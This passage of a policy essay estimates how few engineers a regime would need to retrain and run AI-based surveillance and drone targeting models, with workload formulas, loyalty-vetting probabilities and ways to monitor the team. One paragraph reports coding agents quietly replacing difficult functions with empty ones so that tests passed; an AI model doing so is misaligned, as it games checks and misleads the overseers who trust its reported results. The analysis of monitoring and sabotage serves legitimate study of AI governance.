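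Someone must then judge the scores, because no calculation can determine whether a new model is better if it finds more striped trucks but also flags more civilian ones. A commander could fix a rule in advance, such as at most one extra false alarm for every ten trucks found. Software could then approve any model that satisfied the rule, without anyone signing off each release. That would save time, but the power to release models would pass to the people who could change the rule, the test images or the program that applies them.

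Installation is mostly automatic wherever the devices have a connection. The US Navy, for example, can now update its underwater drones when they surface. Elsewhere, technicians have to load the update by hand. Ukraine exports only encrypted models from its training platform, so that Russians who capture a drone can't easily copy its software. A technician who handles such a file doesn't need to be trusted much if the drone rejects any file without a valid digital signature. The person who holds the signing key has to be trusted completely, because they can install anything.

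### Upkeep of the pipeline

Between cycles, engineers repair broken code, connect new types of camera and control who has access to what. Agents could do most of this, because most of it is ordinary software work of the kind Sumner's agents did, and it often comes with tests that show whether a repair has worked. But an agent that can change the pipeline has as much access as a human administrator, so the people who instruct it and review its changes belong to the trusted team. Some faults occur at night, which affects how many of these people are needed.

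A team that relies on agents also risks having outsiders cut off its access to them. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, mentions that US export controls had made Fable, the model behind the Bun translation, unavailable at the time of a meeting with Sumner. If a team had shrunk because agents did its work, losing them could suddenly leave it too small. A ruler could guard against this by running a freely available model on government computers, although such models tend to be somewhat less capable.

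### Hours and trust, job by job

The table below gives rough hours for one update of one small model, with 5,000 new pictures of a disguised truck. All the hours are assumptions, though the figure for labelling by hand is based on a measured seven seconds per box. The total is 118 hours by hand and 26 hours with heavy automation. Testing and release account for 22% of the hours by hand and 46% with automation, because software saves less time on judgement than on drawing boxes or writing code.

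| Job | Hours by hand | Hours with automation | What people still do | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing failures | 8 | 1 | Report missed trucks and follow up the reports | Low, unless one person can bury the reports |
| Gathering examples | 20 | 3 | Decide what to look for and find rare examples | Low |
| Labelling | 20 | 4 | Define the target and settle doubtful pictures | Low for labellers whose work others check; high for whoever defines the target or instructs the labelling model |
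| Training | 16 | 1 | Direct the agents and review their changes | High |
| Testing | 24 | 10 | Choose the test images, confirm the answers and judge the results | High |
| Release | 2 | 2 | Approve the model, or set the rule that approves it | High |
| Installation | 8 | 1 | Deal with devices that fail to update | Low for technicians; high for the holder of the signing key |
| Upkeep of the pipeline | 20 | 4 | Supervise repairs and control access | High |

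## Estimating the size of the team

Governments rarely disclose how many people can retrain the models behind their cameras and drones, so an outside analyst has to build the number up from parts. The amount of human work is the easiest part to calculate:

people = (models × cycles a year × human hours per cycle) ÷ hours one person works in a year

Suppose a state retrains each of its twenty models every two weeks, or 26 times a year. Each update takes 30 hours of human work, slightly more than the 26 hours assumed earlier for a heavily automated update, for a total of 15,600 hours a year. If one person works 1,650 hours a year, which is about 41 weeks of 40 hours after leave, illness and training, the state needs nine or ten people. If AI agents reduced the human work to three hours an update, the total would fall to 1,560 hours, which one person could do.

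Every number in this example is an assumption that readers can replace with their own. The number of human hours per cycle is the hardest to estimate and affects the team size most. If people did everything by hand, at 118 hours a cycle, the same twenty models would need 37 people.

Three hours a cycle is optimistic, since the earlier estimate allowed ten hours for testing alone. To reach three, the team would have to reuse test images people had already checked and let a fixed rule approve most releases. That might work when a familiar truck appears against new scenery, but it would work badly for a new vehicle, because somebody would first have to identify it.

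The formula also counts each model separately, which overstates the work when several models need the same repair. Of the 26 hours in the earlier estimate, people spent 12 on noticing the failure, gathering pictures, labelling them and looking after the pipeline. If one paint scheme caused all twenty models to fail, the team could do that work once, then spend 14 hours on each model for training, testing, release and installation. A round of updates would take 292 hours instead of 520, and fewer than five people could keep up. In practice, less of the work could be shared between models, because satellite pictures are little help to a model that detects trucks from a low-flying drone.

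A yearly average doesn't show how much work the team would face in its worst weeks. If all twenty models failed at once and each needed 30 hours of separate work, the total would be 600 hours. Ten people on 40-hour weeks would take a week and a half, and the drones would keep missing trucks in the meantime. To finish in one week, the state would need 15 people, some of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year.

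### Why the team does not shrink to one

One person may be able to do a year's retraining, but nobody can be available for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the state wants a team member on duty day and night, it needs 5.3 people to fill that one position. A ruler who fears sabotage may also want a *two-person rule*, under which nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 10.6 people, or about eleven.

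These eleven people need not be added to the nine or ten in the first example, because people on duty can retrain models during their shifts. Two seats provide 17,520 hours of attendance a year, more than the 15,600 hours of work. The team needs only the larger of the two numbers, provided that the people on the night shift have the right skills.

This limits how far automation can shrink the team. Twenty models with 26 retraining cycles each make 520 cycles a year, so two permanently filled seats provide about 34 staff hours per cycle. Once the human work falls below 34 hours per cycle, further automation reduces the workload but not the number of people. At three hours per cycle, the eleven people would spend 9% of their time on retraining.

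Retraining probably doesn't need people on duty at night, though. If a repair takes a week, starting it at three in the morning instead of nine makes little difference. A faulty release is more urgent, since a new model might start marking civilian cars as military trucks. Even then, the people using the software can often switch it off until the team is back. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that American soldiers disabled algorithms in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for finding targets and assigning them to weapons, when they noticed a loss of accuracy.

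If weekday work is enough, filling two seats takes 4,160 hours a year, which is the work of 2.5 people, so three in practice. Somebody must still be on call at night and at weekends. This takes few working hours, but people can't do it every week. If each person is on call one week in three, a state that wants two people within reach at all times needs six. Those six can also fill the weekday seats, so the minimum falls from eleven to six.

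The team falls to three if one person may deal with emergencies alone, but that exception weakens the two-person rule. The obvious emergency measure is to restore the previous model. Anyone who could do this alone could also restore a model that doesn't recognise striped trucks and claim it was a precaution.

A two-person rule would double the team if the second person had to be present all the time, but it would barely change the team's size if that person only had to approve new models. Spending two hours checking each of the 520 releases would take the second person 1,040 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job.

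### Spare people and distinct skills

The 1,650 hours allow for holidays and ordinary illness, but not for an engineer who becomes seriously ill, resigns or flees the country. The state would have to vet a replacement before giving them access to the models, so a team just large enough to do its work would fall behind as soon as it lost someone.

Software developers measure this danger with a project's *truck factor*, the number of people whose sudden loss (by being hit by a truck, for example) would leave it unable to continue. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) gives the truck factors of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The paper's program uses each file's history to identify the developers who know it well enough to maintain it. It then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who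 knows the most files, and stops when fewer than half of the files have anyone left who knows them. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

The truck factor was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. Only a quarter had a truck factor above about four, although Linux, the operating system, reached 57. Some projects with low truck factors had many contributors. In Sprockets, a tool for building websites, two of the 61 contributors had made 95% of the changes.

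The estimate can depend heavily on whom one counts. Homebrew, one of the projects in the study, installs other programs on Mac computers, and thousands of people have contributed the short recipes it follows for each program. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes included and two without them. A coercive perception system has a similar structure, in which many people supply labels and a few understand the pipeline.

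One or two people can hold most of the knowledge behind widely used software, so a very small trusted team is plausible. But such projects could collapse if those people left. Avelino and colleagues asked developers on 62 projects whether losing the people the study had identified would cause trouble. Developers on 30 projects agreed at least in part, while those on 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over.

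Later studies suggest that this is optimistic for volunteer projects. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), which Avelino also led, found that 41% of the projects that had lost all their key developers fully recovered. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) looked at 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular. About 90% had lost their whole core team, usually one person, at least once, and 27% of those attracted a new core developer. A single newcomer took over in 10,124 of the 10,518 recoveries.

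Those percentages don't apply to a government, because it can pay people to stay and hire others when they leave. A developer of IPython, a programming tool, told Avelino and colleagues that the project would hire more people if its four main developers left. A more relevant danger is the delay before someone takes over. After the main developer of Metrics, a library that measures how software performs, left, some problems went unsolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. In a war, the models would go out of date during such a delay. A secret project also can't wait for a volunteer who happens to know the code.

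AI agents may make the truck factor harder to measure. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) took the histories of 24 well-known projects and treated part of each developer's code as if ChatGPT had written it. Most versions of this simulation changed the estimates of who the experts were or how many a project had. The simulation assumes that people learn less from code they have copied, so it can't show that they do. But the problem is real for a team whose agents write nearly everything, because the name on a change no longer shows who understands it. Such a team might depend on one person without knowing it. Agents might also make people easier to replace by explaining old code to newcomers.

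An analyst can estimate the size of a trusted team by counting the skills it needs. Suppose the work needs three: knowing the targets well enough to choose test images, running the training pipeline, and controlling the signing keys and access rights. If each person has one skill and the team must keep working after losing any one member, it needs two people for each skill, or six in all. If each person has two of the skills, three people are enough, because every skill still has two holders. A ruler might not allow that, since an engineer who can train a model, choose its tests and install it has more opportunity for sabotage, but keeping the skills separate requires a larger team.

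### What real companies employ

Headcounts from companies that do similar work provide a rough check. NtechLab, one of the two Russian companies whose labelling tasks went to workers abroad, started very small. *The end of privacy* (Turovsky, 2016), an article for the news outlet Meduza, reports that three developers moved into NtechLab's Moscow office in May 2015. They had four servers and took a few months to design and adjust their neural network. In a competition that year, their software beat Google's on one test, by 73.3% to 70.5%, but lost heavily on another.

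By July 2016 NtechLab had fewer than ten employees and an agreement to test its software on Moscow's network of more than 100,000 cameras. A programmer who spoke anonymously said that a team of three had developed the technology for SearchFace, a Russian website that matched photographs to social media accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Site using facial recognition to match photos from Russian social media network sued*.

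Clearview AI, an American company that sells face matching to the police, had 30 employees in January 2025, according to Latka, a business database that took the number from LinkedIn. Such a count can easily be off by several people, and it presumably includes sales staff. Even so, 30 people is a small staff for a service of this size. Its database had reached 50 billion pictures in 2024, and police searches had doubled in a year to 2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

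These companies are good evidence that a handful of people can have all the skills to build and run a face matcher, but their size is a poor guide to the workload. For one face matcher with two cycles a year at 118 hours each, the formula gives 236 hours, about a seventh of one person's year. Even if each cycle took ten times as long, two people could do the work. Most of the companies' employees must have been doing something else, such as developing new products or dealing with customers.

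The headcounts also leave out people who did essential work elsewhere. During the 2016 trial, Moscow's information technology department ran the computing centre that collected the footage. FindFace, the app that made NtechLab famous, came from an advertising agency with two developers and a manager of its own. NtechLab's labellers were not on its staff either.

Ukrainian drone software is closer to the hard case, because the enemy keeps adapting. Swarmer makes software that lets drones coordinate, and Ukrainian forces have used it in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. dev.ua's *For the first time a Ukrainian deftech goes public* reports more than 100 employees, including over 40 developers in Ukraine, while the financial website Stock Analysis lists 49 employees in 2026. The lower figure may leave out contractors or foreign subsidiaries, but neither source explains the difference.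 Both are consistent with a technical staff of about 40. Coordinating drones is a different job from recognising trucks, and Swarmer is also building new products, so 40 is probably more than retraining alone would take.

This comparison is biased because small companies with powerful products attract attention for being small. Megvii, a Chinese company that began with face recognition, had 2,349 employees in 2019. It sells many products, and most of its staff would not belong to any one trusted team. But anyone who looked only at NtechLab in 2016 would underestimate how many people such companies employ once they have many customers.

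### Twenty people instead of two thousand

People discussing military AI often cite a much larger saving in staff. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell, according to Probasco. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of the software's productivity.

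The 20 people who used the automated targeting system were operators. They looked at what the software had found, chose targets and passed them to the units that would fire. They didn't retrain the models, so the hundredfold reduction is evidence of how many people a ruler needs to use such a system, but it is almost no evidence of how many are needed to keep it accurate.

The many people who maintained the system worked elsewhere. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, found companies and connected them to the project, and another, MORSE, tested what they produced. Engineers from the companies joined the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, the soldiers went to the developers to improve it.

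If each of the 21 companies had two engineers who could alter what the system recognised, there would be 42 of them, twice the size of the targeting cell. This is only an illustration, because some of the companies supplied cloud computing or the user interface and had no control over the models. The Pentagon also wasn't trying to keep the number of people small. It sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose algorithm worked best, which takes more people than giving it to one team.

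The project ran about four 90-day rounds of development, testing and feedback a year, far fewer than the 26 assumed above. The two rates are not directly comparable, because each round changed much more than one model. CSIS adds that a separate body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, produced the computer-vision models. AI agents may have reduced the number of maintainers since then. The government might be using agents to write and test the system's code, but as of 2026 neither it nor its suppliers had said so publicly.

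### Low, middle and high cases

The table combines the workload, the cover and the spare people. All its inputs are assumptions. The team needs enough people for the work or for the cover, whichever takes more, plus one spare person for every five, with a minimum of one spare.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Cycles a year for each model | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Human hours per cycle | 3 | 30 | 30 |
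| People for the work | 1 | 9.5 | 33 |
| Kind of cover | Two people on weekdays, one on call | Two people on call at all times | Two people on duty day and night |
| People for the cover | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Spare people | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Size of the team | 4 | 12 | 40 |

In the low case, the size of the team depends most on the kind of cover the ruler wants. Four people could easily do the work, but keeping two people on duty day and night would take 13. More automation would not reduce that number. A ruler could keep the team to four only by accepting slower repairs at night and trusting one person to handle emergencies.

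In the middle case, the team's size depends mostly on human hours per cycle. At 60 hours the team would need 23 people, while at three hours it would need only seven, enough to staff the on-call rota. How far the hours fall will depend more on how much of the testing a state is willing to leave to agents than on how fast the agents write code.

The high case depends on the number of models. It assumes 70, one per system, based on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of more than 70 systems that use AI to strike targets. If those systems shared 20 models, a team of 13 could maintain them, even with two people on duty day and night. A team of 40 would be too small if some systems had several models each.

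A dozen people is a reasonable starting point for a state that retrains about twenty models in a war and has good AI agents. A city that only matches faces could manage with about four, since its models change slowly and its police add names themselves. Both figures are estimated minimums. A government may employ many more, as the Pentagon did, because it wants competing suppliers or because nobody has tried to make the team small.

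The count also excludes nearly everyone who works with the system. CSIS estimates that the Maven Smart System has about 80,000 users, but using it does not by itself make someone part of the trusted team. Labellers are also excluded when others check their work.

Some people outside the count still have power over the system. The company that supplies the AI agents could withdraw them, and if human work then went back to 118 hours a cycle, the dozen people in the middle case would have to do the work of 37. The estimate also covers only one pipeline. If the army, the police and the intelligence service each insisted on having their own models and staff, the ruler would have to find three trusted teams.

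## How far the team can be vetted for loyalty

Before a ruler lets an engineer retrain the models, security officers can check the engineer's bank records, relatives abroad, past employers and social media posts. These checks can reveal debts that a foreign spy could exploit, or membership of an opposition party. They can't establish what the engineer would do if the ruler ordered the team to make street cameras track striking nurses, and even the engineer may not know that in advance.

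The political scientists Scharpf and Gläßel point out in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that superiors can observe competence but not loyalty. A candidate who can't program will fail a programming test, but a disloyal candidate can give the same answers as a loyal one. Vetting therefore lets some disloyal people through, and the damage depends largely on how many posts the ruler has to fill.

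### Why a small team is easier to vet

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply, and 50 of them (5%) would turn on the ruler given the chance. Screening rejects 80% of those 50, so ten get through. It wrongly rejects 20% of the 950 loyal candidates, which leaves 760. Of the 770 people who pass, ten are disloyal, or about 1.3%.

If each member of a team of 12 has a 1.3% chance of being disloyal, the chance that all of them are loyal is 0.987 to the 12th power, or about 85%, so the team has about a 15% chance of including at least one disloyal person. For a workforce of 300, that chance is about 98%, and the ruler should expect about four disloyal people.

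A small team also lets the ruler be more selective. The table compares the screening above with a stricter kind that rejects 95% of the disloyal and 60% of the loyal. The team sizes of 4, 12 and 40 are the earlier low, middle and high estimates. Every input is an assumption.

| Size of the team | Chance of a disloyal member, no screening | With the screening above | With stricter screening | Qualified candidates needed for stricter screening |
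|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 5% | 3% | 11 |
| 12 | 46% | 15% | 8% | 32 |
| 40 | 87% | 41% | 23% | 105 |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 98% | 86% | 785 |

Stricter screening halves the risk for a team of 12, but it turns away 20 of the 32 candidates, nearly all of them loyal. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the same dilemma in systems that predict who threatens a regime. A low threshold for suspicion harms innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. China has swung between tightening and abrupt loosening. A ruler with only a dozen posts to fill can tolerate many false alarms if the country has enough engineers.

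A two-person rule would reduce the danger further, because a saboteur would usually lack a partner. In the example, the chance that a team of 12 includes two or more disloyal people is only about 1%.

These calculations assume that loyalty is fixed and that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. Both assumptions are probably false for a dozen people who share an office. They may have studied together or recommended one another for the job, and they would all hear about a massacre at the same time. In the extreme case, all twelve would react identically to any order. The chance of trouble would then be 1.3% instead of 15%, but it would involve the whole team, so the two-person rule would be useless.

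Loyalty can also change after vetting. An engineer who passed every check in peacetime might turn against the ruler if the police shot a cousin. These calculations therefore give a fair idea of how risk grows with team size, but they are a poor guide to how a team would behave in a crisis.

### Why rulers distrust capable people

A ruler's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous if they turn, a problem known as the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed it in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off in autocracies.

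In the model, a plotter offers the vizier a reward for betraying the ruler. The plotter may be strong or weak, and a competent vizier is better at telling which. Suppose that betrayal is worth 10 to the vizier if the plot succeeds and costs 20 if it fails, because the ruler takes revenge. Staying loyal is worth nothing either way. If half of all plotters are strong enough to win, a vizier who can't tell them apart loses 5 on average by joining, and so always refuses. A vizier who can tell them apart joins the strong ones and gains 10 each time. (The numbers are invented, and the original model is more general.)

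Both viziers want the same things, so checking their opinions or finances would not distinguish them. The incompetent one is loyal only because betrayal is too risky. Harsher punishment would not deter the competent one, who joins only plots that will succeed. A ruler who fears plots therefore has a reason to hire the less able candidate and accept worse work. An engineer who maintains a city's cameras is in the competent vizier's position, because the footage may show how large an uprising is before most people know.

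In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called the model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence a "toy model", like the simplified atoms in high-school physics. Such models give a rough idea of how something works but are often useless for precise forecasts. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin found that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes, which makes the ruler favour loyalty over competence even more. This would be a problem for a coercive perception system, since harsher repression also gives people more reason to evade the cameras, and the ruler would then need better engineers.

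Scharpf and Gläßel cite a rival theory by McMahon and Slantchev, who argue that rulers should always hire skilled guards and limit the guards' resources. That advice suits generals better than engineers, because a ruler can give a general fewer tanks, but an engineer can't repair a model without the power to alter it.

### Who joined Argentina's secret police

Scharpf and Gläßel tested a related idea on Argentina's last dictatorship. Intelligence Battalion 601, the regime's main secret police unit, ran the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. They had career records for all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom had served in the battalion. They compared officers' chances of joining the battalion according to their place in their graduating class.

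An infantry officer who had graduated at the top of the class had about a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with about 9% for one at the bottom. The army retired officers it didn't promote, so those with poor marks risked losing their careers, and doing unpleasant work that others avoided gave them a way to stay. Officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than others of similar class rank. The battalion also tended to put its weaker recruits into the department that carried out the kidnappings.

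In Egorov and Sonin's theory, rulers may prefer mediocre subordinates. Scharpf and Gläßel quote an officer in the Greek military police who said, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." They add that mediocre people also have more reason to volunteer.

The Argentine records are strong evidence about who joined the secret police, but they don't show whether the underachievers were more loyal once inside. Most officers at the bottom of their class never joined, and class rank and background together explained only a small part of who did. Scharpf and Gläßel expect the link between underachievement and joining to weaken where secret police work is less arduous, because high performers are then more willing to do it. Retraining models is much less gruelling than kidnapping people, so a regime may find it easier to recruit talented people to write software for the secret police than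 to work in its detention centres.

Career pressure could still affect engineers. Scharpf told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that the same logic applies to criminal networks and even companies. If AI agents make it harder for ordinary programmers to find work, a government job may become the best career still open to more of them, as it was for Argentina's failing officers.

### Can AI agents make mediocre loyalists good enough?

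A ruler would no longer have to trade skill for loyalty if a loyal officer with modest technical skills could do an expert's work by instructing AI agents. Gunitsky writes that autocrats could avoid this trade-off by using AI either to watch their subordinates or to replace them. Giving a less skilled subordinate a capable AI assistant is an easier form of replacement.

AI agents can already write most of the code needed for retraining, so the ruler can now consider people who know military vehicles well but program badly. With more candidates, the ruler can screen more strictly for loyalty. For retraining, the trade-off between loyalty and skill is probably much weaker than it was a few years ago.

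It is less clear that agents help judge the result. When Sumner's agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, an experienced programmer noticed. A loyal but inexpert officer might see that every test had passed and approve a model that no longer recognised striped trucks. More capable agents will make fewer such mistakes, and a second agent could check the first one's work, but somebody still has to decide which is right when they disagree.

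Egorov and Sonin argue that incompetent subordinates stay loyal because they are poor judges of which plots will succeed. If they are right, a good AI agent could also make an incompetent officer more dangerous, because the officer could ask it to assess the ruler's chances of survival or to hide a weakness in a model. A ruler could have the agents refuse such requests and record them. That might keep the officer both useful and harmless, but the people who set those restrictions would have to be competent and loyal.

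### Keeping engineers in the country

Vetting engineers does little good if they then leave. IT specialists began to flee Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and according to Gunitsky the Kremlin responded with favours instead of threats. It deferred conscription for technology workers, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised the workers' mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation that September, IT workers received waivers.

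China has relied more on restrictions, though most public information about them comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek earlier in the year.

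By late September, the restrictions also covered the spouses and children of some heads of AI and chip companies, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Beijing planned to add more people over time. Executives who travel abroad have a strong reason to return if their families can't leave China. Border rules announced the same month go further by allowing exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

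Russia adopted these measures because it needed programmers throughout its economy, and China adopted its own to stop foreign rivals from acquiring its technology. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) gives their purpose as protecting trade secrets. Neither country designed the measures for a team that retrains police cameras. They are therefore good evidence that governments regard technical staff as hard to replace, but weak evidence of how governments treat the few people with access to an automated surveillance or targeting system.

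A regime that needs only a few engineers may still have to keep thousands because, Gunitsky argues, it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train replacements quickly. It might need image specialists this year to deal with painted trucks and sound specialists next year to deal with a quiet drone.

Strict vetting means the country needs even more qualified engineers. In the earlier example, a team of 12 needed 32 qualified candidates. If only one qualified engineer in ten were willing to do this work, the country would need 320 of them. If half of those 320 emigrated, 16 of the rest would apply and about six would pass, leaving the ruler with half a team. China's officials seem to think they can be more selective. They add people to the travel list for their strategic value, regardless of seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers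 at private firms*. But the reported plan to lengthen the list suggests they may not be sure whom they will need.

Keeping people in the country does not make them loyal. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate whose choice of how loyal to be affects the ruler's chance of survival. As Scharpf and Gläßel summarise the theory, skilled people stay passive when the ruler is in danger because they expect any successor to need them too. A travel ban can stop them from taking a job in California, but they could still do their current job under the next president. The ban may also encourage the most ambitious young researchers to leave before they are important enough to be barred from travelling, a risk Bloomberg mentions.

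### Watching officials with AI

A ruler who can't be sure of people's loyalty can try to watch what they do. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians can't perfectly observe their preferences or behaviour. AI lets politicians observe more by combining records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

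Staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, reportedly used AI to scan messages at the Environmental Protection Agency for statements that were "anti-Musk, anti-Doge, or anti-Trump". Democracy Forward, a campaign group critical of the Trump administration, refers to these reports in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions Without Proper Guardrails*. Scanning messages this way finds people who complain in writing, but a careful saboteur would stop complaining as soon as news of the scanning got out.

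China has tried a more ambitious system, which Chen (2019) describes in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the software with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative's new car. If the estimated chance of corruption was high enough, it alerted the authorities. From 2012 it caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

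The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote. One researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county all switched the system off, and a disciplinary official elsewhere who still used it spoke of "enormous pressure". Some officials objected that no law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases.

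Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from people who built or used the system, and none of the local authorities responded to Chen's questions. China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees in the same period. The system's 8,721 cases were about 0.6% of that total, and they came from roughly 1% of the country's administrative area. The system may have caught people ordinary investigators would have missed, but these figures don't show that it caught unusually many.

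China's national government still wants to use AI to find corruption. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports guidelines from eight agencies that call for AI to look for rigged bids. In Zhejiang province, software flagged several public projects and people then investigated them, as with Zero Trust. The investigators found that an administrator named Feng Jiang had taken bribes to pay off members of bid review committees. A court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison.

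Disloyalty is harder to detect than bribery. A bribe usually leaves money that investigators can look for, whereas an engineer who would refuse a future order has not yet done anything. Disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns from earlier corruption cases to train Zero Trust. There are thousands of those cases, but so few engineers have sabotaged a recognition model that developers of a similar system for disloyalty would have almost no examples to train it on.

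False alarms would be a serious problem in such a small team. Suppose software checks each of 12 engineers once a week and wrongly flags loyal engineers 1% of the time. It would run 624 checks a year and raise about six false alarms. A ruler who dismissed everyone the software flagged would lose up to half the team each year, probably without finding a traitor. The ruler would do better to have a person investigate each alarm, which is easy with six a year.

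Monitoring the work itself is more promising. The pipeline can record every change to the code, the labels and the test images, and a separate AI agent can examine each one. Even an expert would then be more likely to be caught hiding sabotage among thousands of changes. This could deter people who would betray the team's leaders only if they thought they could get away with it, but it would not stop anyone from resigning or working slowly.

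### Who watches the engineers who run the monitor

Somebody also has to maintain the software that monitors the team, and if the engineers who retrain the cameras run it, they can delete alerts about themselves. In computer security, "zero trust" is the principle that a network verifies what its users do instead of trusting them. But system administrators have access that ordinary users lack. *The Sysadmin State* (Hoof, 2025), an essay on the politics of digital security, takes a fictional example from the television series *Silo*, in which people live underground and depend on a vast machine for air and food. Over generations, the janitors and system administrators who understand the machine gain influence, and eventually they establish a surveillance state.

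A ruler could appoint a second team of 12 to watch the first. With the original screening, the chance that at least one of the 24 people is disloyal rises to 27%. But a saboteur in the first team would usually need an accomplice in the second, and the chance that both teams include a disloyal person is only about 2%. This is the strongest argument for separate watchers, but it again assumes that people's loyalties are independent, and two teams from the same university or ministry might become disloyal together.

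The history of secret police suggests that such arrangements often disappoint. Scharpf and Gläßel note that even parallel security forces have struggled to control secret police, who work in secrecy and are experts in espionage. A ruler's engineers would have similar advantages, since they know which records the watchers keep and which changes look routine. A ruler without technical knowledge would also have to decide whom to believe if the watchers reported that an engineer had deliberately weakened a model and the engineer replied that they had misread an ordinary update.

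## What power the team would have over its rulers

A ruler who has vetted a dozen engineers, and appointed another dozen to watch them, still needs somebody to keep the models working. Gunitsky and Schneier argue in *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, October 2026) that this need gives the engineers political power. Gunitsky summarised and extended the article in a newsletter. How much power the engineers have depends on what they could do and how long the ruler could manage without them.

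### From many subordinates to a few engineers

The article's opening, which Schneier's archive *Essays* (2026) reproduces, describes how Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, burst onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a hand-drawn sign that read "Stop the war". In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, who heads the RT network, told an interviewer that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. Simonyan saw advantages in this, because generated presenters need no salary and the police won't search their homes. Generated presenters also can't rebel on air as Ovsyannikova did.

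Rulers have similar trouble with censors, police officers and intelligence analysts, and some governments want to replace officials with AI on a large scale. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has yet shown that it can do this. In a separate paper, Gunitsky calls such replacement "agency alignment via substitution", and calls the alternative of keeping officials and watching them with AI "agency alignment via monitoring".

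The software needs engineers to maintain it, and the ruler doesn't know enough to evaluate their work. A ruler who automates to avoid depending on unreliable people therefore still depends on a few of them, who are harder to observe. The Praetorian Guard was formed to protect Rome's leaders, but in the second century it auctioned the empire.

Rulers could check some of the team's work without knowing how the software works. Any ruler could order a test like the one London's police ran when they put a BBC correspondent's photograph on their watchlist and waited for the handsets to bleep. But such a test covers only the faces and vehicles that the ruler thinks of trying, and it has to be repeated after every update.

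*The Chancellor Trap*, a 2026 paper on AI in government, compares today's decision-makers to the emperors of Ming China, who approved drafts written by others, and argues that such a ruler keeps the authority to say no but gradually loses the practical ability to use it. Officials lower down also have a reason to approve what the software produces, because they take all the blame if they overrule it and are wrong but can blame the software if they follow it.

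### A mutiny that the ruler sees only on a screen

In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary company, sent troops towards Moscow. Putin depended on the security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future ruler who would get warnings of a revolt through machines that sort intercepted messages, filter camera feeds and compile reports from the regions. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the warning by a few hours, or let a recognition system fail at the wrong moment, without having to attack anyone. The article points out that the Praetorian Guard brought down Nero simply by abandoning him for a rival.

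This example works only if the ruler has no other source of news. Prigozhin announced the mutiny online and bystanders filmed the columns, so Putin would have heard of it even if every surveillance camera had failed. A delay of a few hours could still matter, since the mutiny lasted about a day. The scenario is more plausible for a secret conspiracy, which might leave no trace except in intercepted messages. People outside the trusted team could also delay a warning, because someone who runs a dashboard could do so without changing a model.

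### Four ways to use the position

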